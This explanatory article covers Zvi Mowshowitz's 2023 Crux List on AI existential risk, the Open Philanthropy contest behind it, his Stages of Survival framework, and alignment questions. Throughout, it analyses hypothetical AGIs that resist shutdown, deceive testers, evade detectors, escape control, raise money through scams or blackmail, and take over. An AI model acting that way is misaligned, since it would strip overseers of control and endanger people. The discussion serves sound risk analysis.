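# Zvi Mowshowitz's Crux List on AI existential risk

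## Why the list was written and how it is built

*The Crux List* is a long nested list of questions about artificial intelligence that Zvi Mowshowitz published on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, on 31 May 2023. The answers could change someone's estimate of the chance that humanity loses control of advanced AI, with catastrophic results. Some questions are philosophical, such as whether human extinction would be a catastrophe if it were slow, voluntary and pleasant. Others are practical, such as what it would take to get the chip companies TSMC and NVIDIA to cooperate with limits on computing power. Mowshowitz argues that no small set of questions explains why people disagree so widely about the danger.

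Mowshowitz signs his posts "Zvi", and other writers on the subject call him that. He reposts his writing on the forum LessWrong, including a 2021 piece on Covid prediction markets and a 2025 piece on the AI 2027 forecast. He is pessimistic about AI. *Wizards and Prophets of AI*, a draft essay on the Progress Forum, describes him as thinking doom very likely, which places him between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is certain of it, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance at 33%.

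A crux is a question whose answer, if it changed, would noticeably change a person's conclusion. Suppose someone is relaxed about AI because she thinks people could always switch off a system that misbehaved. Whether the switch would work is a crux for her, because she would become much more worried if she came to believe it would fail. It is not a crux for someone who is relaxed because he thinks the systems will never misbehave. *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* (Englander, 2024) uses the word for any uncertainty whose resolution might significantly shift a person's p(doom), which is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity dies out or loses most of its future potential.

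Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches or exceeds humans across most mental work, though Zvi doesn't define the term in the list. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that matter.

### The contest

The list came out on the last day of an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from advanced AI and wanted outsiders to challenge the views behind its grants. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 across six prizes for essays on either of two questions. The first was how likely it is that someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043. The second was how likely it is, if someone develops AGI by 2070, that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe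 because it loses control over an AGI system. They took AGI to mean something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. They called the concept "notoriously thorny" and welcomed essays built on related concepts, such as human-level AI.

The Future Fund, a funder that had since closed, had used almost the same wording about 2070 and loss of control in an earlier competition. It put its own probability at 15% and offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved that figure down to 7% or up to 35%.

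The 2070 question concerns a conditional probability, which Zvi, in *Stages of Survival*, writes as p(doom from LoC | AGI by 2070). "LoC" is loss of control, and the upright bar reads "given". To get the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and then leads to such a catastrophe, one multiplies two numbers:

p(AGI by 2070) × p(doom from LoC | AGI by 2070)

Someone who puts 60% on AGI by 2070 and 20% on catastrophe if it is built multiplies them to get 12%. Someone who puts 20% on AGI and 60% on catastrophe also gets 12%, even though the two disagree widely about both probabilities. A question that is a crux for one probability may not affect the other. For example, progress in chip-making affects when AGI arrives but need not affect whether anyone could control it.

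The list's careful phrasing comes from the contest. Zvi includes questions that bear on the probability of a catastrophe from loss of control, either overall or "conditional on AGI being developed". Because he includes the overall probability and drops the contest's date, the list covers somewhat more than the contest did. It is unclear whether "loss of control" includes cases where people order obedient AGIs to do something terrible, so Zvi devotes a whole group of questions to what counts.

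Open Philanthropy required each essay to address one of the two questions and picked winners by how much they informed the thinking of a panel of its employees. An essay could do this by, for example, changing a panelist's central estimate or identifying a crux. The rules set no word limit, but according to the EA Forum's summary page, *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, essays of more than 5,000 words counted as harder to engage with.

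### Four posts on one day

A catalogue of everything people disagree about is a poor fit for that kind of contest, and Zvi entered a different, much shorter post. He published four posts that day. GreaterWrong's archive gives all four the same LessWrong time stamp and estimates each one's reading time.

| Post | Job | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stages of Survival | Sorts possible futures by how far AGI has come and who controls it | 17 minutes |
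| Types and Degrees of Alignment | Asks what people mean by "alignment" and how much of it each future would need | 8 minutes |
| The Crux List | Collects the points of disagreement, including those the other posts raise | 33 minutes |
| To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens | The contest entry | 9 minutes |

At the end of *Stages of Survival*, Zvi explains how the contest entry differs from the list. For the entry, he chose the few questions most likely to move "the particular minds that are seeking to be changed", which in practice meant the judges. In the list, he tries to include every question that might matter to anybody, and he expects it to show that "almost everything at every level, however large or small, will get disputed".

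In *Types and Degrees of Alignment*, Zvi describes a missing fifth post on how hard alignment would be to achieve, which would have covered the known obstacles and proposed solutions from a neutral standpoint. He thought it would be valuable to include all the cruxes from such a post in the list, but he called the project intractable for now and wrote that he had run out of time. The contest deadline was presumably part of the reason. As a result, the list is thinnest on alignment relative to the size of the subject, and Zvi marks that group as "especially non-exhaustive".

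On 29 September 2023, Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and named six winners. Zvi's entry was not among them. The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within thirty years, and to Quintin Pope, who argued that evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI capability that alignment fails to keep up with. The second prizes went to David Wheaton, who put the default chance of deceptive alignment (an AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals) below 1%, and Zach Freitas-Groff, who used historical reference classes to estimate AI risk. The third prizes went to Michael Cohen, on the safety of AI that learns by imitation, and Alex Bates, on uncertainty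 in the numbers used in AI forecasts.

The contest results are little evidence about the list, because the list was not the entry and Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. In a discussion on the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy's side explained that the judges were looking for the best challenges to their own view, so it was unsurprising that the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the organisation was. That explanation is incomplete, since a good argument that the risk was far higher would presumably have challenged their view as well.

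### What gets a question onto the list

In the opening sentence, Zvi states his rule for including a question. He must either be very uncertain about the answer or have seen people strongly disagree with his view of it, or both. It must also be plausible that changing someone's mind about the question could shift an estimate of how likely catastrophe is.

The rule admits a question even if Zvi is quite sure of the answer, provided enough people have argued with him about it. That must be how "Is everyone who ever claims anything always selling something?" got onto the list. The rule also admits questions that could change anyone's mind, not just his. Englander's definition concerns a person's own uncertainties, and a list of one person's cruxes could be short. Zvi combines his own cruxes with those of everyone he has argued with, so his list will be long even if each person has only two or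 three.

Mowshowitz draws his thesis from the list's length. He had not managed to reduce the questions to a few core ones, and he believes that this failure "reflects and illustrates the problem space". He writes, "There is no compact central disagreement". There are many separate disagreements, which affect one another in complicated ways, and people bring different instincts, experience and knowledge to them and focus on different parts. He thinks this helps to explain why the disputes are so wide and why people on every side are so confident. The list's length cannot establish the thesis by itself, because questions qualify for the list so easily.

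Zvi has a reservation about the form of many of his own questions, which ask how likely a particular event is under particular conditions. He thinks such questions often come from hopeful thinking, or from what he calls backward chaining, which means starting from a desired ending and looking for steps that could lead there. One question, for instance, is whether AGIs might find humans interesting and keep them around for that reason, as Elon Musk has suggested. A person can assign probabilities to several such hopeful possibilities and feel reassured by the total without ever picturing the world in which they would happen. Zvi would rather start from a situation, such as one where AGIs run the world and humans have land and materials that the AGIs could use for something else, and ask what happens next.

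He keeps the other kind of question because it is good for finding where people disagree, even if it is a poor way to work out the truth. Other people's hopeful scenarios sometimes contain ideas a reader has missed, and a reader who wants to persuade anyone has to know the objections in advance, including the bad ones.

### Form and order

Each main question divides into narrower ones, and many of those divide again. For example, the question of how hard it would be to shut down an AGI that had escaped control leads to how much economic damage people would accept to do it, then to how long they would be willing to switch off the internet, then to whether they could switch off the internet at all. The indentation matters for following these levels, and in a note at the top of the LessWrong copy of *The Crux List*, Zvi sends readers to Substack, where he says the list "formats much better".

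Cross-references link the branches of the list. Item 1c, in the group on what counts as a catastrophe, is about a future in which humanity has no meaningful control over the larger universe, and Zvi refers the reader ahead to group 3, on futures that AGIs control. Near the start of group 3, he asks whether such a future could avoid being catastrophic even in theory, and refers back to 1c. Group 3 also repeats item 1p (can the value that saves a future from being a catastrophe lie in the AGIs rather than in humans?) word for word, with its original number. These links make the list less of a tree than it looks. A reader who settles 1p has also settled part of group 3, and anyone counting the questions would count some of them twice.

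In places Zvi leaves a placeholder instead of trying to be complete. One alignment question is whether a strategy, left blank for the reader to fill in, is bound to fail on a system more intelligent than a human. Under reasonable proposals for solving alignment he writes only "[Countably infinite examples]", and under the bad ones, which tend to begin "can't we just…", he writes "[Uncountably infinite examples]". This is a mathematical joke, since a countable infinity can be numbered one, two, three and so on, while an uncountable infinity is too large to number. The entry on useful metaphors is just a note that the potential list is very long. "What else?" recurs throughout, and Zvi invites readers to send in their own cruxes, with or without answers.

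Mowshowitz suggests that readers go to whichever groups of questions seem relevant rather than read from top to bottom, and that they stop to think about any question that had never occurred to them. Readers who care only about what will happen, and not what to call it, can skip the first two groups. He apologises for not having had time to make the list either longer or shorter.

The groups follow *Stages of Survival* for a while, starting with AGIs already in charge and working back towards the present, and then spread out. In order, they cover:

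- which outcomes count as catastrophic, and which catastrophes count as the result of losing control
- whether humans could do well in a future that AGIs control, or keep control of the future while most AGIs are out of their hands
- whether people could shut down an uncontrolled AGI, and whether a pivotal act (something that stops anyone else from building further, possibly dangerous AGIs) is possible
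- whether AI could take over gradually without ever becoming AGI
- how much intelligence matters: what humans might still do better, what is physically possible, and how an AGI could gather money and power online
- how AGI might come about, including the point in training at which it becomes dangerous and the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI
- alignment, and whether AGIs must have goals and pursue them
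- how to reason about the future at all, and whether anyone can influence it
- timelines, overhang (capability already latent in existing models, which better tools could release without new training) and warning shots, meaning visible but survivable failures that reveal a larger danger
- national regulation and international coordination
- what laboratories and governments will do when AGI is close

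Zvi then adds a last "What else?", with questions about whether people can know things without credentials and whether they may disagree with experts. The final entry is "What happens?", with nothing under it.

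## Questions about catastrophe, control and the power of intelligence

The first two groups on the list are about definitions, which can change a person's p(doom) a lot without changing what she expects to happen.

Zvi first asks which futures would count as catastrophic. He considers a permanent dictatorship, a humanity that never leaves Earth, people living in simulations (by force or by choice), and a thriving civilisation that keeps intelligent AGIs as slaves. He also considers futures in which competition pushes nearly everyone down to subsistence, people wirehead (stimulate their own pleasure directly and stop wanting much else), humanity chooses to go extinct, or value is carried by AGIs.

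Defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential leaves these cases unsettled. So does the stricter wording in *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026), taken from the philosopher Toby Ord, which requires the loss to be permanent and irreversible. If people freely choose to die out, someone who cares about potential will see an enormous loss, but someone who cares about people getting what they want may not object. If AGIs live on in our place, the answer depends on whether "humanity's" potential can include theirs. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers on the subject use the term "existential catastrophe" in different ways.

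A small EA Forum poll illustrates how much a p(doom) can depend on the definition of doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers to pick the mildest of eleven scenarios that they would still call doom, on a scale from mass suffering to a world where everyone gets richer and inequality grows. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment, in which AGIs take charge but most people live. One participant estimated that, given AGI, there was a 15% chance of mass death and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass death. Of two people who share that forecast, one who counts only mass death would report a p(doom) of 15%, while one who also counts disempowerment would report 75%. Twenty-one forum readers are poor evidence of what people in general mean by doom, but this calculation doesn't depend on the sample.

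PauseAI, a campaign group that collects well-known people's p(doom) figures, warns that these people define the term differently and often give no time horizon. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano avoids some of this ambiguity by giving a separate probability for each event. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* charts his figures, including 22% for an AI takeover and 15% for the narrower case of a takeover by systems that humans themselves build.

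As evidence that the definitions matter, Zvi cites a Twitter thread of 20 concrete scenarios, where people disagreed strongly about whether most of them were catastrophic. He thinks it would be more correct to ask how much each future is worth relative to the others than to give each a yes-or-no label. Suppose mass death scores 0 and a future where humans stay in charge and do well scores 100. Two people who share the forecast above, with the remaining 25% on the good future, could then see that they disagree only about the score for peaceful AGI rule. If one gives it 20 and the other gives it 90, they value the future at 37 and 79 respectively. Zvi admits that this approach complicates things further, since people must also decide how much extra weight to put on avoiding the worst outcomes.

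The second group concerns catastrophes that could happen without anyone losing control of an AGI. A terrorist could order an obedient AGI to design a plague that might wipe out humanity, or states whose AGIs all follow orders could go to war. Zvi also includes a case from the researcher Andrew Critch, in which AGIs compete in ways people can't follow and the side effects add up to a catastrophe, even though someone could have stopped any one of the systems at any time. Other catastrophes could come from trying to keep control, such as a war to stop AGI from spreading or a dystopia that enforces a ban on it.

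A person who puts 10% each on deliberate misuse, war between obedient AGIs and takeover can answer the contest's question about loss of control with anything from 10% to 30%, depending on which of these they count as loss of control. The choice matters because a method that made AGIs perfectly obedient would remove only the takeover risk and might make misuse easier.

### Survival under AGIs, shutdown and pivotal acts

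Once the definitions are fixed, the risk from takeover breaks into two factors:

p(doom from LoC | AGI) = p(AGIs take control | AGI) × p(catastrophe | AGIs take control)

Zvi's third group of questions concerns the second factor, the chance of catastrophe if AGIs end up in control. Someone who puts the chance of AGI control at 50%, and thinks it would almost certainly kill everyone, has a p(doom) near 50%. Someone who agrees about the 50% but thinks humans would have an 80% chance of doing well under AGIs has a p(doom) of 10%.

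One reason to expect humans to survive is that AGIs that trade with each other might want stable property law, and robbing humans might unsettle it. Zvi asks separately whether such rules would hold at all and whether they would protect humans. AGIs may have better ways to trust each other than courts and contracts. They might read each other's source code, or jointly build a new AGI with known goals and give it the resources to enforce a deal. They could then keep their own agreements and leave humans out. Zvi also asks what precedents confiscation, taxation and the treatment of powerless populations set, and in *Stages of Survival* he says that human history and game theory give little cause for optimism.

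In economics, comparative advantage means that even someone who is worse at everything can gain by trading whatever he is least bad at. An optimist concludes that humans would always have something to sell, but the gain from trade may not be enough to live on. A person needs land, food and energy. If an AGI could turn those into more than the person's work is worth, it would do better by taking them, and the theory applies only if nobody takes anything. So Zvi asks whether there is any set of atoms that AGIs would not prefer to use for something else.

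AGI goodwill is harder to dismiss, because sparing humanity might require little sacrifice. A participant in *Quick polls on AGI doom* estimated that leaving Earth habitable would delay an AGI's settlement of the universe by about a month and lose perhaps one part in a trillion of the value at stake. Even slight kindness would be enough for an AGI to accept that loss. Another participant replied that such scenarios are not stable, and that those who are powerless, worthless and in the way end up dead.

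A singleton has no rivals, so it can spend a trillionth of its resources on humans without losing ground. Among competing AGIs, those that spend anything on humans may, over many rapid generations, lose ground to those that don't. *Types and Degrees of Alignment* raises this concern even about AGIs that care about people as much as people care about each other.

The shutdown questions bear on the first factor. Zvi considers it highly uncertain whether humans would notice an AGI loose on the internet, do whatever it took to stop it, and succeed, though many people assume they would. The AGI might depend on a few cloud services that governments could cut off, or it might have copies in countries that shelter it. It might be making a lot of people rich. It could also pay people to act for it, and then it would be hard to prove whether they controlled the AGI or it controlled them. A worried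 reader adds that shutting down a profitable system takes the same international cooperation as slowing AI development, but against a cleverer opponent.

A milder option than destroying the AGI is to deprive it of income, which other AGIs under human control could do by outcompeting it. That works only if they can match its strategies while obeying laws that it ignores. *The Problem*, an essay from the side worried about AI risk, points out that the AI company Anthropic has tied one of its safety levels to AI that can replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, so at least one developer has treated such AI as something to plan for.

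People worried about AI disagree about pivotal acts. The standard example is using an AGI to melt all the GPUs, the chips AI runs on. If a second or third AGI project would probably be fatal, a workable pivotal act lowers p(doom). But it requires an AGI strong enough to stop everyone else and aligned enough not to kill people in the process, and the weakest AGI capable of this may already be too strong for anyone to align. Zvi also asks whether the act would wreck the economy, require a surveillance state or create a singleton, which brings the reader back to the definitions. Someone less worried may think no such act is necessary, perhaps because AGI will stay so expensive that few groups ever build one. In that case an attempt could only do harm, so Zvi asks how closely people's willingness to try would match the real danger.

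### What intelligence can do

Much of the disagreement about whether people could shut down an escaped AI is about how capable it would be. Worried readers compare humans with other animals, which have no say in what humans do, while relaxed readers point out that the cleverest people do not run the world. Some of the relaxed readers cite studies that they say show intelligence beyond a modest level brings no more money or success.

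Zvi calls that claim disputed and asks what would explain it. If other people punish the very clever, or if very high intelligence in humans tends to come with other problems, the pattern may not carry over to AGIs. A levelling-off among humans is also weak evidence about much larger gaps in intelligence. Someone who still expects extra intelligence to stop helping near the human level should think AGIs are less likely to take control, and should worry less about nearly every later question.

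Another potentially reassuring comparison is with companies and governments, which can do things no individual can and which people have lived with for centuries. Zvi asks whether they are superintelligences in the relevant sense or "just a bunch of people", and whether corporations are rather dumb, repeating habits that once worked. The comparison can also raise p(doom). If many ordinary minds working together can match a brilliant one, AGIs need not be individually brilliant, because many well-coordinated copies would be enough.

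An AGI would also need ways to act on the physical world. Zvi asks whether nanotechnology or synthetic biology could give it new powers, whether existing laboratories would be enough, and how much it could work out by calculation without running experiments. Someone who thinks experiments are unavoidable expects delays, failures and chances for people to notice what the AGI is doing. Robotics matters too, because an AGI that still needs people to do physical work has a reason to keep them around. But an AGI could persuade people without a laboratory, and it could earn money online by trading, selling software, hiring people, running scams or blackmailing someone.

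Even if people can control their AGIs, they may choose not to. A human who has to understand and approve each step slows the system down, and an AGI that must make its plans understandable may have to give up the best ones. Zvi compares these losses to those from micromanaging employees. Careful firms can survive if the losses are small, but if they are large, firms that loosen control will drive the careful ones out of business, and control can disappear without any AGI rebelling. Using AGIs to supervise other AGIs might be quicker, but he asks whether humans would still have meaningful control.

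### The worked example: *Stages of Survival*

In *Stages of Survival*, Zvi puts these questions in order. He calls it a "fake framework", meaning a simplification to use where it helps. He begins with five possible end results:

1. The world permanently has no AGIs. He calls this the Dune solution, after the novels in which humanity has banned thinking machines.
2. Humans keep control of AGIs and avoid catastrophe.
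3. Humans keep control and cause a catastrophe.
4. AGIs take control and the result is not catastrophic.
5. AGIs take control and the result is catastrophic.

The classification of many futures depends on how a reader answers the definitional questions. In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak describe one world where AIs treat humans like "benevolent gods" and another, "Paperclipalypse", where a superintelligence has no need for humanity. Paperclipalypse is plainly result 5, but the first world is result 4 only for readers who can accept losing control of the future.

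Zvi then uses letters to describe how far the world has got. A base model is what comes out of the main training run, and scaffolding is the software people build around it so it can plan, use tools and act.

| State | What is true |
| --- | --- |
| a | No base model could become an AGI without a new training run |
| b | At least one could, with enough scaffolding, but nobody knows how |
| c | At least one could, and people know how |
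| d | AGI exists under human control |
| e | AGI exists and some of it is outside human control |
| f | Most AGI is outside human control, yet humans control the future |
| g | AGIs control the future |
| h | AGIs also expand aggressively through space |

A number gives the level of access. At level 1 there is a single model, AGI or controlling group. At level 2 there are a few, with restrictions on who can use them. At level 3 many people have access or, in the later states, many AGIs compete. By default the world drifts towards later letters and higher numbers, and going back is usually much harder.

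In b1, one laboratory has a model that could become an AGI and keeps it locked away. If the laboratory releases the model without realising what it could become, the world moves to b3. Whether that happens depends mainly on how much hidden capability safety tests reveal before release. If the laboratory finds the right scaffolding first, the world moves to c1. The move from b3 to c3 depends on whether everyone will have the missing know-how once someone discovers it. The move from c1 to c3 depends on whether the laboratory and its government can keep the model restricted.

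At c3 anyone with enough skill can build an AGI, and many will want to. Whoever builds one first could attempt a pivotal act to stop everyone else from building one and hold the world at d1. If nobody tries, or the attempt fails, the world reaches d3, where many people have access to AGIs.

The step from d3 to e3 needs only one person to set an AGI free. Zvi points out that people had already tried to "free" Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, so we can't count on nobody wanting to. His list includes the question of whether people can have their own AGIs without being able to release them. Even if releasing them were illegal, someone would still have to hunt down the ones that escaped, which is the shutdown problem again.

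At e3 the outcome depends on shutdown and on whether looser control brings an advantage. To keep the world at e3, humans would have to hold the uncontrolled AGIs to a fixed share of resources, for example with taxes heavy enough to take away their profits. Zvi thinks this would require very strong international coordination and intrusive government. Otherwise the world moves, perhaps through f3, to g3, where many AGIs compete and together control the future. He includes state f for completeness, and if a reader thinks it could last, he considers that a crux, or at least a disagreement over definitions. Whether g3 leads to result 4 or 5 depends on the questions about property, comparative advantage and goodwill.

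If each of the five steps from b1 to g3 had an 80% chance of happening once the one before it had happened, the whole path would have a chance of about 33%. But these figures depend on how long the barriers to each step have to last. A barrier with a 10% chance of failing each year has a 65% chance of failing within ten years and a 93% chance within twenty-five. This is why Zvi looks for a stable stopping place and not just a delay.

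Stopping early can also raise the probability of catastrophe given AGI, even as it lowers the overall probability. The worlds that deliberately stay in state a are probably the careful ones, which would have had better odds with AGI too. Suppose 30 worlds in 100 are careful and would face a 10% risk if they built AGI, while the other 70 would face a 50% risk. If all of them build it, the risk given AGI is 38%. If the careful worlds don't, the risk given AGI rises to 50%, but the share of all worlds that end in catastrophe falls from 38% to 35%.

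A reader's comment under the post objects that AGI may not be very powerful. It might provide the equivalent of one Einstein for half a data centre's worth of computation, and self-improvement might add only a factor of two or so. Some AIs might become dictators, but chance would play a large part, as it does for gifted human politicians. The commenter thinks such a world would look much like ours and would not clearly fit any of the five results, and that these categories are mutually exclusive only if AGI has nearly godlike powers.

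This is a good objection to the drift from e to g, since a few expensive Einsteins outside human control could remain a nuisance for centuries. Zvi complains that people who believe AGIs could never generally outcompete humans give no concrete reason, but this commenter gives one. That reason holds only if AGI levels off near the best human minds and stays expensive to run. If the price fell far enough for a company to run a million Einsteins, the AGIs could have a decisive advantage even if none were godlike.

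## Questions about building, aligning and governing AGI

*Stages of Survival* is mostly about what happens after a laboratory has trained a powerful model. In the second half of the list, Zvi asks instead when the danger begins. A system might become an AGI at one point in its development and gain the means to do harm at another. People might lose the chance to prevent a later catastrophe before either happens. For example, a model halfway through training might learn enough about its situation to behave well whenever people test it. Later attempts to align it would then appear to work but fail.

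If the danger can appear during the main training run, safety tests just before release come too late. Laboratories would have to test the model as it trains, keep it off the internet and filter its training data. If the danger appears only in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, they have more time. So Zvi asks whether laboratories will align a system throughout training, or build a highly capable one and try to align it afterwards.

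He also asks what kind of systems the first AGIs will be. They might resemble today's large language models with scaffolding, follow hand-written rules, or be uploads (software copies of human minds). Most practical experience with alignment comes from language models, so it would be less useful if AGI took another form.

### Self-improvement and takeoff

Zvi spends a single line on recursive self-improvement, asking what it would require for AI to build better AI that then builds better AI again. A reader of the LessWrong copy proposes defining AGI by this ability. A system would count as an AGI once the human part of the research is over and it needs only time and a working data centre to reach superintelligence.

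Another reader objects that speed matters too, and imagines a system that starts 1,000 points below the average human on a scale of how well it acts in the world. It gains its first 100 points in a week, but each further 100 points takes five times as long as the last. Reaching the human average would take about 2.4 million weeks, or 47,000 years, so the system threatens nobody even though it improves itself without limit. The first reader accepts that the definition needs a deadline of a few years.

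By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of AI research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models, and that OpenAI still called humans central to the work.

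In a simplified case where agents did 46% of all research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only about 1.9 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The evidence partly answers Zvi's question. AI can already speed up its own development, but the largest gains depend on automating the last few tasks that still need people.

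People use "fast" and "slow" takeoff to mean different things. Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be startling. Others use "fast takeoff" for a single "seed AI" that improves itself within days or months, before anything comparable exists. People who agree that the seed AI is implausible can still disagree about whether takeoff will be slow by Christiano's definition. According to a commenter on the LessWrong essay *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, Christiano now gives a slow takeoff only a 40% chance.

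A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but it would also give companies and governments years of profit from AI and strong reasons not to stop. Zvi doubts that takeoff speed is the right question, since it may only reflect the circumstances in which AGI is created. A secretive lab that finds one missing idea might get a fast takeoff and no rivals, while a dozen companies training ever larger models might get a slow takeoff and a race. Someone who compares those two futures may be reacting to the number of rivals rather than the speed.

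*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that AI capability had not jumped sharply by spring 2026, even though companies were using AI heavily in their research. The seed AI is now hard to defend as a forecast, because many less capable systems already do some of that work. But a commenter points out that danger may not grow steadily even if capability does. It could stay near zero for several generations of models, then climb quickly once a model can fool its testers. It is still an open question how fast the later part of takeoff will be.

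### What alignment would mean

Before asking how to align an AGI, Zvi asks whether the concept of alignment is coherent, and to whom or what the system should be aligned. *Types and Degrees of Alignment* lists ten targets, including doing what the user says, what he meant, what is best for him, and what society wants. These targets conflict, since an AI ordered to gamble away a user's savings cannot both obey him and do what is best for him. Zvi thinks builders must choose one main target. A reader replies that people manage, if imperfectly, to serve their families, their countries and humanity at once.

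Zvi also describes six kinds of alignment, and thinks existing methods achieve only the first.

| Kind | What the AI would do | Zvi's doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragile | Usually behave as its makers asked, but fail in unfamiliar situations or when users trick it | It may not help once the AI is smarter than people |
| Friendly | Care enough about humans to spend resources on them | Competition may wear it away |
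| Human-level | Care about people roughly as much as people care about each other | Human history is not reassuring |
| Strict | Follow its instructions to the letter | People would dislike the results of almost any instructions |
| Strawberry | Do a limited task, such as making two strawberries with identical cells, without disruptive side effects | It may not lead to a good future |
| Robust | Reliably produce outcomes people value, even in new situations | It may not be a coherent idea |

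Another reader objects that these are not all the same type of thing. This reader sees fragile alignment as an engineering method, thinks strict alignment looks like a mathematical mechanism, and takes the other four as descriptions of a system's outward behaviour. A builder does not have to choose between a method and a result, and several fragile methods might together produce robust behaviour. The objection is fair about fragile alignment, because Zvi describes both how developers specify what they want and how the AI then behaves. It is weaker about strict alignment, which he describes only by what the AI does.

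### One try, and what carries over

One crux is whether alignment must work on the first try. Much of this part of the list comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which gives 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker systems. But he argues that if they run an unaligned system able to kill everyone, nobody will survive to learn from the mistake. He thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

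Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the first builders of AGI to have little time and only one try at aligning it. He predicts that two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his reply, *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi agrees with most of Yudkowsky's essay but finds this prediction the least convincing. He argues that AGI might depend on an insight, or on a team's skill, that rivals fail to copy for a long time. The first builders would then have longer to prepare, though they would still have only one try.

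The danger of having only one try depends on how much carries over from weaker systems. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that methods built for GPT-3 never had to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only had to get from one model to the next and could improve their methods each time. But if alignment had a 99% chance of surviving each upgrade and nobody could repair a failure, it would have only a 61% chance of surviving fifty upgrades. The odds are much better if people notice failures and fix them.

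The disagreement is largely about whether people would notice these problems. Yudkowsky expects some to appear only when an AI sees that it could defeat its makers. Zvi is a little more hopeful about deception. It is common in humans and even in dogs and cats, so he thinks researchers should be able to produce it early in a safe system, but he doubts that a quick patch made there would work in a dangerous one. If some problems are beyond what people can imagine, no one can practice solving them in advance.

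### The 22 difficulties

Zvi also lists 22 difficulties and asks how big a problem each one is. Nearly all come from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, and Zvi mostly keeps its order, except that he moves corrigibility to the front.

Corrigibility means letting people correct a system or shut it down. Yudkowsky says it conflicts with pursuing goals, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot values delivering coffee at 10 and being switched off at 0. If there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off, leaving the switch alone is worth 8 and disabling it is worth 10. Its designers could add a reward of 12 for being switched off, but then the robot would want to press the switch itself. A reward of exactly 10 makes it indifferent, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula that avoids both faults.

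A second difficulty is that an AI's capabilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a wrong goal may go uncorrected because it produces perfect behaviour in every training case. Yudkowsky compares this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced humans who invented contraception. Zvi isn't sure about each step but thinks the conclusion is probably right. The comparison with evolution is also a crux, and Quintin Pope won one of the contest's first prizes for arguing against it.

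The third question concerns tools that detect bad intentions inside a model. If developers train a model until the detector stops finding any, they may have removed the intentions or taught the model to have ones that are harder to detect. The detector finds nothing in either case, so they need other evidence to tell which happened.

In several of these entries, Zvi has already taken a side. He writes that corrigibility "is anti-natural", that alignment "lacks a simple core" and that "we have no idea how our current AIs work". A reader who disagrees can only answer that the supposed problem isn't one. A neutral wording for corrigibility would be "How likely is a very capable AGI to resist correction, and could training prevent it?" For alignment, it would be "Does alignment have a simple core, and could training find it?"

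The wording is more pessimistic than Zvi's own view. In *On AGI Ruin* he calls himself "a mild corrigibility optimist", because some people accept removal from power when they value the procedure that removes them. He still thinks the problem is close to impossible, and that almost everyone needs to hear how hard it is. Stressing the difficulty may be appropriate in a warning, but it makes it harder to find where people disagree, which is the purpose of the list.

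There is also some evidence on the neutral version. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* notes that current agents usually accept new instructions mid-task without resisting, though they are capable enough to understand the argument about the coffee. Commenters reply that these agents do not yet pursue goals consistently enough for the problem to appear. The evidence therefore partly answers the question for present systems but leaves it open for more capable ones.

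### Agents and easy alignment

The coffee argument applies only to a system that pursues goals, and Zvi asks whether an AGI must be one. A language model that predicts what people write has to represent their plans, which might enable it to plan under the right conditions. Developers could try to build a system that only answers questions or works in a narrow field, but they would give up some usefulness and perhaps a strategic advantage. Zvi also asks whether it is plausible that nobody would turn such a system into an agent at the first opportunity.

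That last question now has an answer. OpenAI and its competitors deliberately build agents because people want AI that can finish long tasks. Whether intelligence requires goals is still an open question, but even if it doesn't, that would lower p(doom) only if developers were willing to build AI without goals.

Alignment might also turn out to be easy. One hope is that human values are a "natural abstraction", a concept that almost any capable learner would form, like the concept of a tree. An AI could then learn what humans value just by learning to predict the world. But it would also have to act on those values. A con man may understand exactly what his victims value and use that knowledge to rob them. So Zvi asks both whether this natural abstraction exists and whether anyone could find a training method that makes an AI adopt it as a goal.

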